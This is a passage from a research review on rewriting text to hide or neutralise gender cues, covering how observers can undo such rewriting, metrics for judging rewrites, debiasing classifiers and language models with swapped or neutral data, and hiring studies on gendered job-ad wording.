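"Clip" means that anything below 0 counts as 0. If $\pi$ is 50%, a text that raises $p$ to 75% has a leakage of 0.5. A text that leaves $p$ at 50% has a leakage of 0, and so does one that makes the model 95% sure of the wrong sex. Of eight versions of the same cases, the one with swapped words was the most private by leakage, plain accuracy and two standard scores for probability forecasts. But its AUC was 0.18, which is as informative as 0.82, and it fell to sixth place when the versions were ranked by how close their AUC was to 0.5.

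Once Duong and colleagues told the model about the swap, it could recover the true sex in most cases. They also told it the rules behind the other edited versions, which mostly removed words or replaced them with neutral ones, and with those versions it inferred less than before. This is good evidence that neutralising hides sex better than swapping does, at least for explicit cues.

A writer who flips her apparent gender is safe only as long as the observer can't tell that she has done so. Suppose 100 of 1,000 writers use the program, and the classifier is right about 90% of the untouched texts and wrong about 90% of the rewritten ones. An observer who trusts every guess gets 820 writers right, and one who reverses every guess gets only 180 right. An observer who can pick out the rewritten texts and reverse only those guesses gets 900 right.

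### Spotting a rewritten text

In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) tested whether a program can detect that a text has been rewritten. They studied texts rewritten by three programs that disguise the writer's identity, not the writer's gender. They used two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, to estimate how predictable each word was in its context. Rewritten texts tended to contain more unlikely words, and a classifier learned to recognise this pattern.

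Mahmood and colleagues built 160 versions of the detector. The best version on each of four test sets had an F1 score between 0.77 and 0.95, with an average of 0.87. These scores are slightly inflated because they chose the best versions using the same tests, but half of all the versions still scored above 0.72. Texts that had fooled an author-identification program were, if anything, easier to detect.

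The results for the three programs vary widely around that average. On one collection of mostly academic texts, the detectors' error rate was 7% for a program that simplifies sentences by rule and 72% for Mutant-X, which searches for a few effective word changes. Current language models write far more smoothly than any of these programs, so a detector that looks for clumsy words would probably miss many of their rewrites. A detector might still catch a rewrite, though, if it reads as machine-written and the writer's other posts don't.

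People can spot altered text as well. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) mixed real film reviews with versions altered by TextFooler, the word-substitution program that Faustini and colleagues compared with IDT. Judges told them apart correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

### Retraining the attacker

An observer who has a copy of the rewriting program can go further by running it on texts by known authors and training a new classifier on the output. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ...* (Zhai, Rusert and colleagues, 2022) did this with posts by 15 bloggers, again to identify the author. The table shows how often the classifier named the right blogger. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

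| Classifier trained on | Original posts | Posts simplified by rule | Posts rewritten by Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Output of both programs | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Simplified posts only | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Mutant-X output only | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |

On the standard test (top row), the two programs cut accuracy from 76.7% to an average of 47.5%. If the observer knows only that the writer used one of the two, retraining on both raises accuracy to 66.4%. If the observer knows that the program was Mutant-X, accuracy rises to 75.7%, which removes nearly all of the protection. Mutant-X was also the harder of the two to detect, so a program can be relatively hard to detect and still give little protection against an observer who knows it was used.

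Training on output from a different program than the writer used helps less, and in one case it did slight harm (48.5% against 50.7%). A writer who uses a private or unusual program is therefore better off than one who uses a popular one.

Retraining is just as easy for gender, and labelled text is much easier to find. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* replaces every explicit cue with its female form, so that all the letters say "she", then trains new classifiers on the result. Because these words are now the same in every letter, they carry no information about gender, as they still would if "he" and "she" were swapped. Whatever the new classifiers can still predict must come from implicit cues.

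With language models, the attacker often doesn't need to retrain anything, since a sentence in the prompt was enough to undo Duong and colleagues' swap. Protection can also be very uneven. In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025), prompting a model to disguise a text clearly lowered the average performance of programs that check who wrote it, but for one of two groups of writers the drop was small. A prompt based on each writer's most revealing habits reduced the difference. Someone deciding whether to rely on such a tool therefore needs to know the result for writers like her, not just the average.

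### Why the judge must be a different classifier

Many of the programs in earlier sections train against a gender classifier. If the same classifier is then used to evaluate the output, a high score shows only that the training worked. The program may have found words that this classifier weighs too heavily and that a different one may ignore. IDT's success rate, for example, fell sharply against a different type of classifier. The model in *GRASP* scores its own rewrites during training, so those scores can't also be used for the final evaluation.

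A separate judge should also be accurate. Of the 23 papers in Krishna and colleagues' survey, 14 used a small, simple neural network as the judge. Such a network correctly identified the style of lines from Shakespeare and their modern versions 83.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the larger RoBERTa model.

The choice of judge matters even among capable language models. Duong and colleagues had a model judge which of two texts revealed more, then repeated the comparisons with other models. The verdict changed in 124 of 504 comparisons. In 119 of them a clear difference appeared or disappeared, and in only five did the verdict reverse. But changing the judge also changed the overall ranking of the seven versions of the court judgments, so a small advantage measured by one judge doesn't mean much.

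### What similarity scores miss

The best-known measure of meaning preservation is BLEU, which counts short word sequences that the rewrite shares with the original or with a human rewrite:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the rewrite's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the other text, and $B$ is a penalty for short output. BERTScore allows for synonyms. It represents each word as a vector that depends on its context, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. Embedding similarity compares one vector per sentence.

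All of these measures give higher scores to rewrites that stay close to the original, so they are a poor guide when the closest rewrite is false. For example, if the original is "My husband loved the soup," the rewrite "My wife loved the soup" keeps four of the five words but is untrue. "The person I came with really enjoyed the soup" is true and reveals less, but only two of its nine words match the original.

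Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) designed a test for this weakness in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*. For each original sentence, they made one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that stayed close to the wording but contained an error. In one of the rewrites with an error, China's president has lunch with "the Brazilian first lady" instead of the Brazilian president. The table shows how well each measure agreed with human ratings of content, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

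| Measure | Output of ordinary rewriting programs | Test with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), asked for a rating | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Pauli and colleagues suspect that the older results looked good because the successful rewrites in those collections happened to resemble their originals. Their own test is deliberately hard and doesn't include gender. But changing "sister" to "wife" is the kind of error they planted, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to gender rewriting.

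Mir and colleagues propose masking the words that carry the style before comparing two texts, so that a program isn't penalised for changing them. This works for many styles, but it could make the comparison less reliable for gender, because the masked words would include "sister" and "wife" and the comparison would miss errors in those words.

Doyen and Todirascu note that similarity of meaning may be a poor measure of neutral rewriting because it is insensitive to changes of form, and neutral rewriting has to change the form. A French sentence left in the masculine would score at least as well as a good neutral version.

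### How similar is similar enough?

Word-substitution programs filter substitutes by similarity, and the threshold largely determines their success rate. TextFooler accepts a substitute if the cosine between the two word vectors is at least 0.5. With that setting, it turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Morris and colleagues asked people whether such changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and those of another program 2.70. To reach about 4 ("agree"), they had to raise the similarity threshold to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and reject any change that a grammar checker flagged. TextFooler's success rate at fooling a sentiment classifier then fell from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews and from 86.6% to 10.6% on film reviews.

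Nobody has repeated this for gender, but the published success rates of word-substitution programs that rewrite gender probably count many rewrites that careful readers would reject. Reddy and Knight preferred a threshold of 0.8. They used different word vectors, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the substitution of paninis for burgers suggests that 0.8 was too low.

### Fluency

Only 10 of the 23 papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed measured fluency, and nine of those used perplexity. Perplexity has no upper limit, so a few terrible sentences can dominate an average, and unnatural sentences can score well if they use common words. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2's perplexity barely correlated with human ratings of fluency in English (0.13 on one task and 0.06 on another).

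Grammar checkers are easier to interpret. Using the checker LanguageTool, Morris and colleagues found that half of TextFooler's rewrites had more errors than the originals, including some that people hardly ever make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". But a checker would accept the sappy motorbike, and it may count a writer's deliberate slang as a mistake. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier on sentences that people had labelled as acceptable or not. Mir and colleagues measure naturalness with a classifier trained to distinguish human sentences from a program's, so it is also a detector of rewritten text.

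### Language models as raters

Despite Llama's 0.82 on planted errors, language models may not be a good replacement for similarity scores. Mukherjee and colleagues compared GPT-4's and people's ratings of reviews that programs had rewritten from negative to positive or the reverse. In English, the correlation was 0.92 for whether the sentiment had changed, but only 0.42 for meaning and 0.43 for fluency. Embedding similarity did better on meaning, at 0.54. A small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, did much worse than GPT-4 on the same English texts, with 0.16 for sentiment, 0.24 for meaning and 0.17 for fluency.

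The two studies may not conflict. A planted error is easy to see, while the outputs of ordinary programs differ in small ways that people also disagree about. Both studies also used models that are now far behind the best. Still, anyone who uses a model as a rater should test it first. Duong and colleagues had three models rate how much content a text had kept, and two failed a control in which the text hadn't changed.

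### What nobody asks the readers

Researchers judge all these measures against human ratings, which they often collect carelessly. Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer*, examined 97 papers, 69 of which used human raters. They couldn't establish who the raters were in 45% of the evaluations. Only 31% of the evaluations that used crowd workers had any quality control, 20% of the papers reported how far raters agreed, and four released the ratings. Most rated about 100 texts per program. At that sample size, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

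People's judgement of a rewrite can depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues object to asking whether two sentences are "similar", because people may say yes when only a word or two differs. They ask instead whether the change preserved the meaning. The burger review shows why this difference in wording matters.

Briakou and colleagues also list the names researchers gave to the qualities they asked about. About 20 of these are for style, including "formality", "politeness level", "highest agency" and "similarity to the target attribute". None refers to the gender a reader infers, although six of the papers dealt with gender. Krishna and colleagues didn't ask their raters about style at all, because they thought untrained people would find it too difficult. Faustini and colleagues' annotators judged reviews as good or bad and rated their fluency. Xu and colleagues' annotators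 did guess the writers' gender, but from unaltered sentences.

Asking raters how male a sentence sounds tells them what to look for. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) offers a better model. It mixed original and altered texts and had people classify each one. For gender, researchers could ask readers who probably wrote each text, allow "can't tell" as an answer, and then ask how sure they are and which words led to their guess. The answers would show whether readers guess at random or are reliably wrong. Researchers could also ask what else readers believe about the writer, which would reveal false details introduced by the rewrite, such as a customer having a wife.

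## Does rewritten text make classifiers and language models less biased?

Whether rewriting makes decisions fairer depends more on what a program does with the rewritten text than on how well the text hides someone's gender from readers. An employer who sorts job applications with software can rewrite the training data, so that the program learns from altered text but still reads applications as people wrote them. The employer can instead rewrite each new application just before the program reads it, or do both.

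If only the training text or only the text being judged is rewritten, the program learns from one kind of text and judges another. Rewriting both avoids this mismatch, but the rewriter's mistakes can then affect both training and judgement.

### Borrowing sentences from the other gender

*GenWriter* rewrites only the training data. Soundararajan and Delany describe each woman in sentences that people originally wrote about men, and each man in sentences about women. Their program works like this:

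1. It starts with a store of 500 BiasBios biographies, 125 each of male nurses, female nurses, male surgeons and female surgeons. GPT-4o turns every sentence into a template by replacing names, pronouns, places, dates and employers with labelled blanks. "She graduated with honours in 2006" keeps only "graduated with honours in".
2. Each template gets a category: demographics, education, work or life outside work. Soundararajan and Delany labelled 200 biographies by hand, and a classifier with 94% accuracy labelled the rest.
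3. For each sentence in a new biography, the program looks for the most similar template in the same category about someone of the other gender. If the cosine similarity is below 0.68, the sentence stays as it is.
4. GPT-4o fills the blanks with details from the new biography, including the person's own name and pronouns.

They rewrote 300 biographies in this way, 75 from each group, and trained a BERT classifier on them to tell nurses from surgeons. They also trained one classifier on the original 300 biographies and another on versions that GPT-4o wrote from a plain prompt. The test set was 9,764 biographies in their original wording, except that GPT-4o had removed job names, titles and qualifications from the first sentence.

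| Training biographies | Average class accuracy | Gap for nurses | Gap for surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.55% | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| Plain prompt | 85.11% | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| GenWriter | 89.15% | −0.01 | 0.03 |

A negative gap means that the classifier recognised a smaller share of the men than of the women. Of the 502 male nurses in the test set, the classifier trained on the original biographies missed about 45 more than it would have at the women's rate. After training on GenWriter's versions, it missed about 5 more. For the 627 female surgeons, the number of extra misses compared with the men's rate fell from about 50 to about 19.

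### Who gained

A gap can narrow because the disadvantaged group does better or because everyone else does worse. The published figures allow a rough check. Average class accuracy normally means the average of two shares, the nurses recognised and the surgeons recognised. Combined with the gaps and the size of each group, it gives these recognition rates:

| Training biographies | Male nurses and female surgeons | Female nurses and male surgeons |
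|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 91% |
| Plain prompt | 80% | 86% |
| GenWriter | 87% | 89% |

GenWriter mostly helped the people the classifier had been missing and made the classifier slightly worse for the others. The plain prompt narrowed the gaps only by making the classifier worse for both groups.

The plain prompt was also a slightly odd comparison. GPT-4o had to rewrite a woman's biography the way a man would write it, which changes the apparent author, while the templates come from sentences about people of the other gender, whoever wrote them. GPT-4o also added praise such as "dedicated" and "highly skilled", which Soundararajan and Delany think may have introduced new gender cues.

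The published reductions of 88.9% for nurses and 62.5% for surgeons are less exact than they look because they were calculated from gaps rounded to two decimals. A gap reported as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. Allowing for rounding, the reduction is between 82% and 95% for nurses and between 53% and 71% for surgeons. The nurses' gap also has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points because there were only 502 male nurses.

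The small training set is a bigger worry. Soundararajan and Delany give one result for each version of the 300 biographies, but the results of a model like BERT can vary quite a lot between runs when it is trained on so few texts. A different set of 300 biographies might also have given different gaps.

Some of the rewritten biographies also contain blanks that GPT-4o couldn't fill. For example, one original says only that patients rate a surgeon highly, while the rewrite adds her average star rating but leaves the number blank. Soundararajan and Delany see such blanks as useful hints about what a biography of someone of the other gender would typically include. The hints may help a person writing a biography, but the blanks add strange text to training data.

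### Why the pronouns matter less here than they would elsewhere

GenWriter keeps the pronouns so that people can also use the rewrites as suggestions (Soundararajan, *Reducing Gender Cues in Biographies through Text Rewriting using GenWriter*, 2025).

In this experiment the pronouns probably did little harm. The training set has equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, so "she" doesn't predict "nurse". The original gaps must have come from something else, such as the wording of the biographies or what BERT had already learned from other text. In ordinary data, pronouns would be a strong clue to occupation. Women are 91% of the nurses in the test set, and a classifier trained on data like that could learn to link "she" with nursing. GenWriter would leave that link in place. Removing names and pronouns as well should help, though De-Arteaga and colleagues found that this doesn't close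 the gap.

A first name can also be enough to bias a prediction. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025), language models predicted people's occupations from biographies with different first names. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified pastors more often, and dietitians less often, when they had masculine names.

### Danish reviews, to English and back

Christiansen and colleagues compared rewriting only the test data with rewriting both the training and test data. They rewrote Danish Trustpilot reviews by translating them into English and back with Google's translation service. Their classifiers labelled each review negative (one to three stars) or positive (four or five).

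Translation made the groups' language more alike. The number of different words fell by 36%, and each group's use of the 1,000 most common words moved 9% to 26% closer to the overall pattern.

They divided reviewers into six groups by gender and age, and scored each classifier by its F1 on negative reviews. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group scores, so it reflects age as well as gender. The table shows four of their nine classifiers. BERT and LASER are language models that turn each review into numbers, which a simpler method then uses to classify the review.

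| Classifier | No translation | Test reviews translated | Training and test reviews translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, nearest neighbours | 0.200 | 0.151 | 0.107 |
| BERT, support vector machine | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.150 |
| LASER, support vector machine | 0.164 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| LASER, regularised logistic regression | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.120 |

The largest cut in the gap was 47%, from 0.200 to 0.107 (first row of the results). The abstract attributes this cut to translation at test time, but the classifier had been retrained on translated reviews. Translating only the test reviews cut the gap by at most about 27% (third row). Retraining also widened some gaps, by 39% in the second row.

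In the last row, retraining more than tripled the gap but made the classifier much better. Before retraining, the gap was small because the classifier performed badly for all six groups, with F1 below 0.05 for each. Afterwards, F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.73.

Translating only the test reviews narrowed the gap for eight of the nine classifiers, but it often reduced even the lowest group score. This happened with all five BERT classifiers and with LASER's nearest-neighbours classifier, whose lowest score fell from 0.428 to 0.420 and highest from 0.628 to 0.571. Christiansen and colleagues call this an ethical dilemma, because the fairer program serves every group worse. With LASER's other three classifiers, the lowest score rose by about one point.

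Evening out style at test time can help a little, but retraining on the evened-out text may help or hurt. Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick got a larger improvement on blogs with de-boosting, which targets words that one group uses more than the other.

### Editing an application before the program reads it

Rewriting at the time of decision suits people who can't retrain the program, which now includes most users of large language models. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, tested two ways to do it. One removes all references to gender. The other makes two versions of the text, one about a man and one about a woman, and averages the model's answers:

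$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,M(x_{\text{man}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,M(x_{\text{woman}})$$

Here $M$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The model reads the same pair of texts whatever the applicant's gender, so the original pronouns can't affect the result.

They fine-tuned six open models to tell attorneys from paralegals in BiasBios, using training data in which 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. A model trained on such data learns to treat "she" as evidence. If $f^*(x)$ is the probability of "paralegal" based on the job-related content alone, and $s$ is the gender stated in the text, then under their assumptions

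$$\text{logit}\,M(x_s) = \text{logit}\,f^*(x) + \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{paralegal})}{P(s \mid \text{attorney})}$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so with the 95% split, the last term multiplies the odds of "paralegal" by 19 for a woman and divides them by 19 for a man.

If a biography's content suggests a 10% chance that the person is a paralegal, the model gives 68% for the woman's version and 0.6% for the man's, an average of 34%. If the content is evenly balanced, it gives 95% and 5%, an average of 50%. Averaging ranks the two biographies correctly but greatly overstates the first probability. The model would give 10% and 50% for truly neutral versions.

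The experiment fits this reasoning. Matton and colleagues tested the models on data with the pattern reversed, so that 95% of the attorneys were women. Here, AUC measures how well a model ranks paralegals above attorneys, and calibration error measures the gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies.

| Treatment | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.271 | 0.572 |
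| Neutral version | 0.919 | 0.079 |
| Average of man's and woman's versions | 0.913 | 0.176 |
| Retraining on balanced data | 0.938 | 0.067 |

Both kinds of rewriting worked almost as well as retraining on balanced data, and the neutral version gave much better probabilities. With a second fine-tuning method, the two AUCs were again almost equal (0.942 and 0.945). The benefit was far smaller for models that had not been fine-tuned on skewed data. Their AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.785 with neutral text and to 0.792 with averaging.

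This test favoured rewriting because it put the bias mainly in explicit cues. To reverse the pattern, Matton and colleagues had Claude Opus change the gender in many biographies. The reversed test presents 276 of its 291 paralegals as men, but only 48 were men originally, so at least 228 of those biographies had been written about women. Any implicit cues in them still suggested a woman. The training data associated women with being paralegals, so these cues led the model towards the right answer. In real applications from male paralegals, implicit cues could mislead the model, and neither treatment would remove them.

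### Language models that learn from swapped text

Language models learn about gender from enormous collections of text, long before anyone adapts them to sort biographies. Some researchers therefore rewrite that text.

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, paid 524 crowdworkers to help create 98,583 pairs of texts in which the second text changes a person's gender, race or age. About 70% of the rewrites change gender, making the person a man, a woman, non-binary or of unspecified gender. The researchers trained a rewriting program on these pairs, and it handles grammar better than word lists do. It correctly changed "her friends cheek" in "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek" to "his friends cheek", while a rule-based program wrote "him friends cheek".

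The researchers then ran the program over RoBERTa's training text, replacing passages instead of adding copies, and trained a new model called FairBERTa on the result. They did this with both a 16-gigabyte and a 160-gigabyte collection.

| Gender test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias (lower is better) | 36.1% | 19.9% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
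| CrowS-Pairs (50% is ideal) | 52.3% | 51.9% | 55.0% | 51.5% |

HolisticBias counts how often a model assigns significantly different probabilities to sentences that describe people differently. CrowS-Pairs counts how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. It has 262 gender pairs, so the change from 52.3% to 51.9% is a difference of one pair.

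The 16-gigabyte comparison is cleaner because Qian and colleagues trained both FairBERTa and RoBERTa themselves, whereas for 160 gigabytes they used the published RoBERTa. FairBERTa did as well as RoBERTa on ordinary language tasks, averaging 84.65 against 84.29 with 160 gigabytes of training text.

Qian and colleagues also tried rewriting the smaller datasets used to adapt a model to a task. They counted how often a model's answer changed when their program altered the gender, race or age in a test sentence. For RoBERTa trained on 160 gigabytes, the average rate of changed answers over five tasks fell from 4.66% to 3.23%, although on one task it rose from 4.03% to 6.45%. The same rewriting program produced both the training data and the test, so the model may partly have adjusted to that program's edits. Qian and colleagues warn against "fairwashing", in which people use a simple, incomplete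 test to declare a model safe.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran better-controlled experiments on small models. They trained the models from scratch on about 100 million words, which takes around 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. In one experiment, they added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the collection 59% larger. This clearly reduced bias. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced it only slightly, so most of the benefit came from the swap rather than the extra text. Replacing passages with Qian and colleagues' method worked even better, perhaps because it varied the wording more and also covered race.

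In another experiment, Trhlik and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to clean training data by rewriting toxic sentences in milder words. This reduced bias surprisingly little, and much less than deleting the sentences did. They suspect that the rewrites introduced Llama's own style and biases into the data.

### Language models that learn from neutral text

Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'*, tested neutralisation instead. They compiled 692 pairs of gendered and neutral words, and used Vanmassenhove and colleagues' rules to turn "he" and "she" into "they". They then fine-tuned the language models GPT-2, RoBERTa and Phi-1.5 on about half a million words and punctuation marks of rewritten text.

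On CrowS-Pairs, all three models moved towards 50%. GPT-2's best result was a fall from 56.9% to 54.2%, a difference of seven sentence pairs. RoBERTa's score fell from 60.2% to 49.0%, but it ended close to 50% only because two opposite leanings cancelled out. RoBERTa still preferred the more stereotyped version 54.7% of the time when the original sentence expressed a stereotype, but only 40.2% of the time when the original contradicted one.

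Other tests gave mixed results. RedditBias compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped sentences about different groups. By this measure, every version of the fine-tuning increased gender bias in Phi-1.5. After fine-tuning, Phi-1.5 also completed sentences about men and women with hurtful words more often, while GPT-2 did so less often.

Bartl and Leavy compared models fine-tuned on the rewritten text with untouched ones. They had no control model fine-tuned on the same text before rewriting, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself. Trhlik and colleagues' results with duplicated sentences show that this can happen.

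A second experiment doesn't have this problem. In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI* (2024), Bartl and Leavy trained word vectors from scratch on 250 million words, once with the original text and once with a neutralised version. In the vectors trained on the original text, male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an association score of 1.28. Neutralising the text lowered that score to 1.06, and lowered the score for the link between gender and stereotyped professions from 0.97 to 0.76.

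They also took the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning words in the original vectors, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its accuracy was 98% with the original text and 96% with the neutral text. The rewriting had replaced "he" and "she" throughout, but words that used to occur near "she" still occurred near each other, so their vectors remained similar.

All these models are small and old by current standards. Today's chat models also go through post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) finds that this stage affects stories about men and women differently when the prompt states the person's gender. So a developer who cleaned all the original training text could still end up with a biased model.

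### Neutralise or swap?

For rewriting at the time of decision, Matton and colleagues' results slightly favour neutral text over averaging the model's predictions for two versions. With neutral text, the model ranks people about as well, gives better probabilities and has to process only one version. Matton and colleagues still prefer averaging as a default, because a truly neutral version may not exist. For instance, a biography of someone who attended a women's college is hard to neutralise without deleting the college.

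For training data the choice is less clear, since none of these experiments trained the same model on both neutral and swapped versions of the same text. The studies of swapping have better controls and more consistent results, and there is a plausible reason swapping might work better. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 surgeons' biographies, 146 of them about women. Adding a swapped copy of each gives 1,000 with "she" and 1,000 with "he", so the model sees many examples of female surgeons. Neutralising gives 1,000 with "they", which teaches the model nothing new about "she". If it already associates "she" with nursing, that association may remain and affect how it treats an application containing the word.

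Swapping has drawbacks. Adding swapped copies enlarges the data and slows training, and a careless swap produces nonsense, such as the man in *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) who has hot flashes because of menopause. Even a fluent swap can be false. Qian and colleagues' program turned Queen Victoria into a King Victor who never existed. They accept such errors in research on bias but not in tasks that depend on facts, such as detecting misinformation. Swapping only between male and female words also leaves out non-binary people, whom "they" would include.

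Neither treatment removes implicit cues such as "gentle", but adding copies with the pronouns swapped makes "gentle" occur equally often with "he" and "she", so the word is no longer linked to either pronoun. GenWriter keeps the pronoun and swaps the wording around it, so the two methods could be combined.

Another drawback of training only on neutral text is that the model never learns what "he" and "she" mean. Bartl and Leavy, whose neutral word vectors have no entries for these pronouns, suggest neutralising only some pronouns, or only those that refer to people in general. The second option would change "each pupil must bring his book" but not a sentence about a particular boy and his book.

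## Do human readers judge people differently when gender cues are removed?

Retraining a model on neutral or swapped text changes only that model's decisions. Rewriting the text being judged could also limit human bias, because a recruiter who can't tell that an applicant is a woman can't mark her down for it. Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick make this point in *Style Pooling*, where they worry about bias in both human and automatic decisions.

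Most of the evidence comes from hiring. Researchers have changed the wording of job advertisements to see who would apply, and have hidden details about applicants to see whom employers would pick.

### Determined or committed?

Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011), in *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, listed words associated with male stereotypes, such as "competitive" and "leader", and with female ones, such as "support" and "interpersonal". They counted both kinds in 493 Canadian job advertisements. Masculine words made up 0.97% of the text in advertisements for male-dominated jobs, such as plumber and programmer, and 0.70% in those for female-dominated jobs, such as nurse. The share of feminine words did not differ significantly between the two groups.

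Gaucher and colleagues then wrote two advertisements for each of six jobs, one with masculine wording and one with feminine wording. The employer of a nurse is "determined to deliver superior medical treatment" in the masculine version and "committed to providing top quality health care" in the feminine one. Psychology students rated how appealing the jobs were on a scale from 1 to 7. The 63 women gave the masculine versions 4.16 on average and the feminine ones 4.50. The 33 men preferred the masculine versions, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. In another experiment, 118 women each read a single advertisement for an estate agent, and rated the job 3.86 with masculine wording and 4.34 with feminine wording. The masculine version made them expect to fit in less well, but it didn't make them doubt their ability to do the job. When the researchers asked participants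 in two of the experiments what had influenced them, nobody mentioned the wording.

The scores compare masculine wording only with feminine wording, because there was no neutral version. A program that replaced "determined" with a neutral word might therefore have a smaller effect than these differences suggest.

### From ratings to applications

Castilla and Rho's *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (2023) found that gendered wording in job postings had negligible effects on what job seekers did. MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women*, published by Castilla's university, gives the figures. The data covered 296,000 US job postings and 487,000 job seekers. When a posting's wording was more feminine by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between postings), the probability that a woman would enquire,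 compared with a man, was 0.3% higher.

Employers had chosen that wording themselves, so Castilla and Rho also ran an experiment. MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior* reports that they recruited job seekers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 1,500 of whom clicked through to an advertisement for a part-time research assistant. Each person saw a randomly chosen version with words like "supportive" and "sensitive", words like "assertive" and "outspoken", or neither. The wording had no significant effect on whether women applied. Only about 500 people saw each version, and not all of them were women, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points, but the larger study makes a big effect unlikely.

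One likely reason the effect on ratings doesn't show up in applications is that real job advertisements contain far fewer gendered words than the ones used to test ratings. Gaucher and colleagues' masculine test advertisements averaged 8.4% masculine words, or about eight per 100 words, while real advertisements for male-dominated jobs have about one. A program that neutralised a real advertisement would have very little to remove. But Castilla and Rho's experimental advertisements were also deliberately gendered, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

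Rating a job also takes little effort, while applying for one takes time, and pay, location and qualifications matter much more when the job is real. A slightly less appealing advertisement changes a woman's decision to apply only if she was close to undecided. The students in Gaucher and colleagues' study were rating jobs for course credit, and probably few of them were looking for jobs such as plumbing.

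### "Ingeniero" or "ingeniera/o"

Job advertisements in Spanish normally contain an explicit gender cue, because the usual word for an engineer, for example, is the masculine "ingeniero". In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) tested the effect of removing this cue from advertisements on Get on Board, a site for technology jobs in Latin America. Between April and November 2020, the site's staff edited a random selection from 2,535 advertisements. They avoided masculine forms where they could, and otherwise gave both forms with the feminine first, as in "ingeniera/o".

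Overall, the editing changed the share of women among applicants by −0.1 percentage points (standard error 0.69), so the true effect probably lies between −1.5 and +1.3 points.

Del Carpio and Fujiwara found that the effect of editing an advertisement varied with the share of its neighbours (advertisements with similar job titles, posted within three days) that the staff had also edited. Where that share was low, at about 20%, editing raised the share of women by 3.7 percentage points, which is substantial relative to the average of 14.6% for unedited advertisements. Where more of the neighbours had been edited, the effect was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

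Del Carpio and Fujiwara think women treat neutral wording as a sign of what the employer is like. In a second experiment, women who had trained for technology jobs read two invented advertisements. They expected firms whose advertisements were neutrally worded to be more inclusive, employ more women and offer better work-life balance. The effect was much larger when the previous advertisement had used the other wording. Neutral wording did not change whether the women thought they met the job's requirements.

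If this explanation is right, a tool that neutralised every advertisement on a site would remove the benefit, at least in the short run, because applicants could no longer compare advertisements by their wording. The wording can also mislead applicants. On Get on Board the wording was random, so a woman who applied because she expected flexible hours had no good reason to expect them.

Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, made a smaller change to 1,898 German advertisements, altering only the job title, for example from "Entwickler" ("developer") to "Entwickler:in". In business and management, applications from women rose by about 50% and applications from men didn't fall. The change had no effect in marketing and sales, in IT as a whole, or in all three fields combined.

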